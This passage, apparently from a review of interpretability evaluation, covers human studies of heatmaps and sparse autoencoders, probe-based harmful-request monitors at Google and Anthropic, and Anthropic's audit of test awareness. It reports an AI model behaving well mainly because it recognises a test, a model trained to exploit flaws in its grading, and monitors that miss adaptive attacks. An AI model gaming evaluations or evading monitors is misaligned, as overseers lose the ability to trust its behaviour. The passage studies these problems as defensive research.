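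Researchers have kept using feature visualisation since then, but some now use it as one aid among several. In their main experiments, for example, Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic image from a newer version of the method next to nine photographs and their heatmaps.

### Judging a classifier with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A third of the images were correctly labelled, a third were unaltered but mislabelled, and a third had been slightly altered to fool the classifier.

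| Aid shown with the confidence score | Everyday objects and animals, % right | Dog breeds, % right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. The unrelated heatmap came from software that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using any information about the classifier, so it serves as a null control. On everyday images, the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant.

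Nguyen and colleagues found a more favourable result when they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. People with heatmaps then beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 points on everyday images. People given only the confidence score got about half of this gain. The null control, an unrelated heatmap, brought a gain of similar size, so the benefit need not have come from information about the classifier.

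On the altered dog images, similar photographs often showed a nearly identical breed, which led people to accept the wrong label.

An accurate heatmap may not help people tell whether a classifier's label is right. A classifier may rely on a dog's head both when it identifies the breed correctly and when it mistakes one breed for another, and an accurate map would show the head either way. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants four unlabelled heatmaps of one bird, each for a different species, and asked which heatmap was for the correct species and which was for the species the classifier had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time on each question.

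When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM maps found the correct species 26.4 per cent of the time but identified the classifier's choice 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps carried information about the classifier, but people could not use it to catch mistakes.

BagNet, another method in the study, shows that a true explanation can be hard to read. This network adds up evidence from small regions of the image and chooses the species with the highest total, so its heatmaps are part of the computation. Participants only had to find the heatmap with the most evidence. They succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. They struggled because the heatmaps for the leading species looked too much alike, not because the explanation was false. Printing the total beside each heatmap would have revealed the answer.

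The cause is less clear for ProtoTree, a network that compares parts of an image with stored patches and follows a decision tree. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood the format. But their judgements of ProtoTree's predictions were not reliably better than chance, and their ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's own. This suggests that the network measures similarity differently from people. But *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the activation values that such networks use, so the display may also have contributed.

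### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Researchers can also compare heatmaps with what experts would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The best method, Grad-CAM, overlapped with the reference outlines 26.6 per cent less than the second group did on average, and 76.2 per cent less for lung lesions. It did better than the second group for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

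The result for devices such as tubes and pacemakers is the hardest to interpret. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the outlined area only 35.7 per cent of the time. The map may be wrong, or it may be right and the network recognises these patients by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell which. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the general criticism that people's own reasons are not a correct standard for judging a network's reasons.

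Networks with planted cues, like those that Adebayo and colleagues built, avoid this problem. Building the explanation into the network, as in BagNet, also avoids it. *MedicalPatchNet* does this for chest X-rays and tests the result against Saporta and colleagues' outlines. On the same ten findings, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network, so the design barely reduced performance.

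The radiologists in Saporta and colleagues' study drew outlines but did not use the heatmaps to make a diagnosis, so the study shows where the maps disagree with experts, not whether they help or mislead a doctor. Agreement with outlines may be a poor predictor of whether a heatmap helps. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between how well a heatmap located the object and how accurately people judged the classifier.

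### Predicting a text classifier

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested explanations of two small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, the students saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output on an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

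Half of the network's outputs in the tests were wrong, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer. Because each person answered the same questions before and after seeing the explanations, the change in accuracy measures what the explanations added.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, and two of them produced a statistically significant improvement in how accurately people predicted the network's output in some setting. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the census data. Explanations that show a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on edited inputs. Both estimates are uncertain by about 9 points either way. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by luck even if no method worked.

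The similar examples did not help in the test that relied on memory, where accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the uncertainty. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. This kind of explanation may therefore help only when people can see it next to the question, which would be a fault in the presentation.

Other failures came from what the explanations left out. The network rated one film review positive, and according to an explanation from a method called Anchor, the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that rating. In an edited version of the review, "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", among other changes, and the rating became negative. The explanation may have been true, but it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

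Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. For the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people whether they like an explanation therefore can't replace testing what they can do with it.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Colin and colleagues ran one of the few large user studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on six image models and asked people to click where a latent would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 across the models. People can therefore learn to recognise many latents. The study did not test single neurons in the same way, so it does not show that SAEs made the models easier to understand.

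Participants were most confident when describing the latents of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score of the six models. Even a latent that people describe correctly may have little effect in the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a coherent set of top images does not show that a latent affects the model's output.

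Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five doctoral students 30 minutes to explore a news classifier through an SAE. The students liked the tool, but some doubted the SAE's quality because latents behaved differently when they pasted in part of an example text. The tool showed only short snippets, and words outside a snippet can affect whether a latent is active, so the short snippets caused at least some of these mismatches. The researchers interviewed the students but did not measure whether they understood the classifier better.

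Recent tests of circuit explanations often use language models instead of people. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the parts of a circuit, and its groups scored as interpretable as those made by people on automatic measures. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested AI agents on 84 circuits with known explanations and found that reliable checking was the main obstacle. Neither result shows that reading a circuit helps a person predict the model.

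Language models are also imperfect substitutes for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict another model's output without using the explanation. Experiments with language models therefore need a condition without explanations, just as experiments with people do.

### An experiment that separates the causes

A researcher can separate the three causes by planting a cue and comparing several groups of participants. Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital tag, and participants have to predict its answers on new X-rays. The first group gets no explanation, the second gets the method's heatmap, the third gets a heatmap the researcher drew to show the tag correctly, and the fourth gets a sentence saying that the classifier relies on the tag. The invented scores below show how to read the results.

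| No explanation | Method's heatmap | Correct heatmap | Correct sentence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 85% | 88% | The method's heatmap is false or incomplete |
| 60% | 61% | 62% | 88% | Heatmaps are a poor way to show this cue |
| 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | The task needs no explanation |

If all four groups scored about 60 per cent, even the correct answer would not have helped, and the researcher would need a different task to draw any conclusion about the method. Nguyen and colleagues' study included a group without explanations and an unrelated heatmap, but no heatmap known to be correct. Adding one would have shown whether an accurate heatmap could help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

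## Use on deployed models

Some companies now use interpretability methods on commercial models to block dangerous requests or to check a model before release. Deployment is a demanding test because real inputs are more varied than those in most experiments. But the evidence is observational, since nobody assigned the methods to companies at random. A company may keep a method because it works, or because it is cheap and easy to install. Adoption is strong evidence for a method only if the company would probably have dropped it had it not worked.

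### From explaining models to monitoring them

Probes are the clearest case of a method that researchers criticised and companies later adopted. Between about 2019 and 2021, several researchers argued that a probe can read a property that the network never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how much worse it predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed the model's predictions. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that probes can read a property from a network with accuracy well above chance even when the property is random noise in the training data and useless for the task. Belinkov's review of probing made the same general point.

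Training the probe better does not answer this criticism. Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its labels, but not that the network relies on what the probe reads. A probe alone is therefore the wrong approach for explaining how a network reaches its answers, and researchers have to add an intervention, as Elazar and colleagues did.

A monitor has the more modest goal of flagging harmful requests. It can use a pattern in the activations that plays no part in the model's answer, just as a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection that the fever did not cause. The pattern only has to keep appearing with harmful requests, including ones unlike the training examples. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. DeepMind's comparison of probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had already shown that a linear probe could detect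 harmful requests almost perfectly on prepared data.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Production traffic turned out to be harder. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models that read and classified each request. Their error measure counted a false alarm ten times as much as a missed attack, because almost all traffic is harmless.

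| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms on short ordinary requests | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.37% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.58% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two better language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also raised false alarms on only 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1 per cent for Flash.

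The linear probe's failure on long prompts was largely fixable. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues had trained it on short prompts, and it missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long ones. One fix was to train a more flexible probe on long prompts, which gave an error of 2.38 per cent but made training 22 times as expensive. The other was to change how the probe combines its scores. The version they chose computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed only 3 per cent of attacks in the long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to detect the attacks, and the fault was in the averaging.

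An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced a probe with a similar error, 2.53 per cent. Choosing a better design lowered the error far more than choosing the best of 100 random seeds, which typically lowered it by 0.3 percentage points.

Even a good probe raises too many false alarms to block requests by itself. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. With the rates in the table, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. When 8 per cent of requests went to the language model Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. But the uncertainty ranges overlap for most of the settings they tried, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

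The selected probe still missed 42 per cent of one set of attacks written by another model, and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their work informed Google's use of probes in Gemini, but the accuracy figures come from prepared test sets, not live traffic.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a probe to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its earlier system, which relied on separate language models. That system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the protected model and increased refusals by 0.38 per cent in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, in which a linear probe first reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations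 during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weights.

The training had to deal with a problem in the labels. Each label covers a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin with an innocent chemistry question. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat that question as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the token at position t the weight

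exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

where z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens. If a conversation has scores of −3, −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. The harmful label then affects mainly the part that the probe already finds suspicious, and the probe can go on treating the innocent opening as innocent. The weighting also punishes confident false alarms heavily. On about 7,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

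Cunningham and colleagues compared four complete systems. Paid testers tried to defeat each one. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
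| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is convincing. In the third system, the first stage used 77 per cent of the compute and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent, so the remaining compute should be about 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55, or 3.5, which matches the table.

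The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the third system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Refusals were slightly more common than in the two systems above it. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were correct, or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

Probes may still add something that text classifiers lack. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score, and the probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's ranking did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. But the main comparisons in both companies' papers compare probes with language models that use far more compute. These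 comparisons do not include a text classifier that uses as little compute as a probe, so they do not show how much of the benefit requires access to activations.

### Testing whether a model behaves well only in tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80 per cent of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

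To investigate, Anthropic steered the model away from treating the scenarios as tests. Four of the steering vectors came from pairs of sentences. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Another ten vectors were the directions of SAE latents for concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction opposite to these vectors at every token.

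All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it start misbehaving. It misbehaved in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios with most vectors, and in 8 to 9 per cent at most. Any strong disturbance might have this effect, so Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE latents, none of which led to misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered, at least for the SAE vectors. The random latents are a less exact control for the sentence-pair vectors, because Anthropic had not scaled those to the same length.

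The highest figure probably overstates the effect of that vector, because it is the largest of 14 results, each from only 100 scenarios. It also does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Steering raised misbehaviour to only a few per cent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios without steering, so awareness of being tested explains only part of the improvement. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors also carried information about ethical behaviour, in which case the steering changed more than the model's awareness.

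SAEs contributed less to this audit than their share of the vectors suggests. Anthropic used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final version. Several latents related to fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on the test scenarios. This supported a suspicion the researchers already had because the model had begun to mention tests more often. In another 50 scenarios, an SAE latent and a vector from a sentence pair each increased several kinds of bad behaviour, so the researchers could have found the main effect without an SAE.

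The SAE latents were also poor predictors. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the latents could separate bad behaviour from good when the model had not mentioned a test. The latents did only slightly better than chance. Steering with them can influence behaviour, but they account for little of its ordinary variation.

### Descriptions of activations in words

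In 2026 Anthropic began using a method that turns activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the second reads only z and produces a reconstruction R(z). Training minimises the average of

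‖h − R(z)‖²

This formula is the SAE's reconstruction error, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of latents. It doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. The finished versions reconstructed 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began writing in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples strongly support the explanation because they exist independently of the method that led to them.

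The descriptions also contain many false statements. For instance, one description of a text on Korean historical records referred to a specific source that the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to remove them. The training objective may be part of the cause, because it gives some reward for claims that are nearly right. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject also damaged it somewhat.

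The first copy is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the original model had not. Hewitt and Liang's larger probes have the same problem in a weaker form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check a statement about the input text, but not one about what the model privately "believes".

The researchers tested such statements indirectly. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of a test if the description of any sampled token mentioned that awareness. This happened in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's awareness up and down, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. It is still unsuitable as an absolute figure,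 because on one evaluation it was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly said it was in a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared AI agents with different tools, which investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Agents with the new method could identify the underlying cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, the search worked well and the new method added nothing. The researchers had changed an earlier marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had reasons for the change, but it could favour the new method.

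The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is simpler. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the calculation. For each layer, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is an activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts, so that J reflects general tendencies instead of one context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

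The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported one cause of error and a fix for it. The original version weights every token position equally in its average, although some positions produce very noisy gradients. If 99 positions give a value of 1 and one gives 1,000, the average is about 11, which describes none of them. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group and learns to discard the bad groups. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. It still produces a single matrix per layer, so this part of the failure could be fixed within the original approach.

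### Selective reporting and missing comparisons

Companies decide which uses of a method to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several investigations in which their method helped, but readers also need to know how often researchers tried it and learned nothing. Four successes would be impressive out of five attempts but not out of 200. Lindsey and colleagues do account for failures in their rough estimate that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

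It is also hard to know what would have happened without the method. An engineer who saw Claude answering in Russian might have searched the training data for mismatched languages anyway. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that used SAE latents for concepts such as deception to select training transcripts for review. The system found some worrying episodes. To show that SAEs were needed, Anthropic would also have to review transcripts selected by linear probes or text search and compare how many real problems each method found.

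Readability and compute affect which methods companies use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives readability as a reason for the new method, since SAEs and circuit diagrams "don't speak for themselves". Text is easier to search and summarise, but a false description is just as easy to read. The method also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so nobody can run it on all of a model's training, whereas a probe can check every token. A company could therefore choose the probe for monitoring even if the descriptions were more accurate.

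## The record of past repairs

Researchers have repaired almost every method described so far, and supporters of a disappointing method often cite earlier repairs as a reason to expect more. The strength of that reason depends on whether the repairs improved the method or only explained away its failures. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science argued about how to tell these cases apart and whether the distinction can show researchers when to give up on a method.

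### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists should judge a whole sequence of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the theories in a programme share a hard core of claims. Researchers protect this core from refutation but are free to change the auxiliary hypotheses around it. For example, if a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws imply, astronomers keep the laws and look for an unseen body pulling on the planet.

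Lakatos thought it was reasonable to keep a theory despite unexplained results, because every theory faces them from the start. If the Earth orbits the Sun, the positions of nearby stars should shift slightly over the year. Astronomers kept Copernicus's theory even though nobody could detect these shifts for nearly three centuries, until instruments became good enough to measure one in 1838.

A programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that neither earlier versions nor rival programmes predicted, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's laws to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its changes only explain failures afterwards, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Its supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and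 when it happened in Russia instead, they found an explanation.

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, added that a known fact can also count as a new prediction if nobody designed the core of the programme to explain it. General relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and this counts as a new prediction because Einstein had developed the theory to solve other problems. The same rule is useful for interpretability. If designers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to have a lower reconstruction error and it does, the repair has worked, but success on a task that played no part in the design would be better evidence for the approach.

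Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that scientists cannot use this standard to decide when to give up. An apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance, so the standard is only useful in practice with a time limit. But for any limit, Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos answered that he meant the standard for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders. They could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failings. Feyerabend thought that a standard under which no one ever has to stop is hardly different from no standard.

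Judging a research programme can be risky, as one of the case studies that Lakatos encouraged shows. In 1974 Peter Urbach judged that the programme of explaining group differences in intelligence-test scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported differences between generations of the same populations that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

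Larry Laudan offered a partial solution by distinguishing between accepting a theory and pursuing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he advised scientists to accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but to pursue the research tradition that is now solving them fastest. Suppose one tradition has solved 50 problems and solves one more a year, while a newer one has solved eight and solves four more a year. A scientist could rely on the first for current work and still spend research time on the second. Likewise, a company can use a linear probe to detect harmful requests while its researchers continue to study SAEs.

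Problems are hard to count because they differ in importance. A bias in an SAE's numbers and a failure to detect harmful requests are one problem each, but the second matters far more to a company that needs a monitor. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the claim that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it progresses faster than all its rivals. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, hold that whether pursuit is rational depends on who is pursuing what, and for which goals. A method's rate of progress is therefore useful only if the problems being solved are ones that keep it from its stated goal.

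### The perceptron's recovery

The history of neural networks includes one of the best-known recoveries of an abandoned programme. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network that learns from examples by adjusting its connections. The simplest version has one layer of adjustable connections. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its output is "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

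where w₁ and w₂ are the learned weights and t is a threshold. Such a perceptron cannot learn to answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1. To answer "no" when both inputs are 0, t must be zero or more. To answer "yes" to each input alone, w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. Their sum then exceeds t as well, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1. More training cannot help, but a second layer can.

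Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that Rosenblatt and others knew about the limits of single-layer networks well before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They also knew that networks with several layers could overcome these limits, but had tried and failed to find a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert analysed the single-layer limits mathematically, but about networks with more layers they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

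David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied that people also fail at some of the tasks in the book, such as telling at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even. This answered the objection but led to no new prediction. He also replied that the single-layer perceptron had always been only a first step, and that more complicated networks might do much more. This implied a prediction that nobody could yet confirm.

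By then many researchers had moved to other work, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. A smaller group kept studying networks that store and recall patterns. Paul Werbos developed a training method for multilayer networks in the 1970s but met resistance to applying it to neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a similar method, back-propagation, and the field grew rapidly.

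In 1969, Lakatos's standard would have counted against the perceptron, because years of work on multilayer training had produced no comparable success. Yet the failure was fixable. The proofs covered only one version of the perceptron, and the case against the others rested on a guess. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the belief that the proofs had ruled out all further progress to the growing funding and authority of a rival approach to AI based on manipulating symbols. Training was also a real obstacle, so scientists had some reason to leave even if they read the proofs correctly.

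The same distinction applies to proofs about interpretability. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers every complete and linear attribution method, so computing the attributions better can't get around it. The proof by O'Neill and colleagues covers only SAEs with a one-step encoder, so it is more like the proofs about single-layer perceptrons.

The perceptron's recovery is weak evidence that other neglected methods will recover. People remember the perceptron because it recovered, and most abandoned programmes that never recovered are forgotten. Even if only five in a hundred abandoned programmes recover, there will be a few famous recoveries to cite. A historian would have to count the failures as well to estimate a new case's chance of recovery.

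### From neurons to latents

Circuit research began with the claim that networks contain features people can understand, and single neurons at first seemed the obvious candidates. But some neurons in vision models respond to unrelated things, such as animal faces and car bodies, which undermined the idea that each feature is a single neuron.

Researchers kept the claim that networks have understandable features, though they could have concluded that it was false. They adopted the superposition hypothesis and changed the unit of explanation from neurons to directions, which they look for with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

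The superposition hypothesis made testable predictions beyond the mixed neurons it was meant to explain, without which it would have been an after-the-fact excuse. It predicted that a small network would store more features than it has dimensions when the features are rare, and Elhage and colleagues observed this. It also led researchers to expect that a sparse dictionary would contain many directions people could understand. They confirmed this with SAEs, although SAEs also find understandable latents in untrained networks. Finally, researchers expected that changing a latent would change the model's behaviour in line with the latent's meaning, as happened when Anthropic's researchers replaced latents for Texas with latents for California.

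The change of unit was therefore progressive by Lakatos's standard. The successful interventions are the best evidence because they depend on what the model does, not on whether a person finds a description convincing. They show that some learned directions can be used to change the model's behavior, but not that the dictionary contains the model's true features.

Neurons may still be the right unit for some purposes. In the *MIB* benchmark, neurons worked better than SAE latents for locating a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Arora and colleagues that found sparse circuits made of neurons in language models. A small set of neurons can carry out a task even if each neuron also does other things. Neurons can therefore still be used as parts of a circuit, even though mixed neurons refute the claim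 that each neuron has one meaning.

### Repairs to the sparse autoencoder

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many changes to the original SAE, which penalizes the strengths of its active latents (the L1 penalty). The table lists five changes and the faults they address.

| Design | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | The penalty makes strengths too low | The penalty affects only the choice of latents |
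| TopK | The same | No penalty, but only the k highest-scoring latents can be active |
| JumpReLU | The same | Each latent has a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | General latents switch off when specific ones are active | Smaller dictionaries inside the full one must also reconstruct the activation |
| TopK with rank stabilisation | Rare latents switch off when the wording changes | An extra training term keeps them above the cutoff |

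**Strengths that are too low.** Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength s, and the SAE has already learned the right direction for it. The SAE then chooses the latent's strength z to minimise

(s − z)² + λz

The best value for a feature of strength s is z = s − λ/2, an underestimate that researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.2 gets 0.1, half its true value.

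In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues pointed out that the encoder both determines which latents are active and estimates their strengths. The first task requires some pressure towards sparsity, but in the second that pressure only causes errors. Their Gated SAE does the two tasks separately. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, it nearly eliminated shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction. To make the comparison fair on compute, the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries that were 50 per cent larger.

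Scaling the strengths back up did not work as well as the new design. The penalty had therefore both shrunk the strengths and distorted the directions, and the new design fixed both problems. But although the Gated SAE improved reconstruction, it did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. When raters judged latents without knowing which design they came from, the Gated SAE scored only 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

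TopK avoids shrinkage because nothing in its training objective reduces the strengths of the chosen latents. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero below its threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a Gated SAE whose two calculations share weights already works this way, so the two designs are closely related. TopK later recovered almost all of the planted features in a synthetic test with equally frequent features, which its designers had not aimed for. JumpReLU failed on the same test.

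**Feature absorption.** Removing shrinkage does not prevent absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one also represents the general feature. For example, let w₁ be the direction for "dog" and w₂ a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes golden retrievers from other dogs, both of length 1. A text about a golden retriever has activation w₁ + w₂. An ordinary SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by using a single latent along w₁ + w₂, which leaves the "dog" latent inactive.

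A Matryoshka SAE discourages this by making smaller dictionaries reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "dog" latent, and each active latent costs 0.2. These are the losses on a text about a retriever:

| Part of the loss | "Dog" latent active | "Dog" latent absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of active latents | 0.4 | 0.2 |
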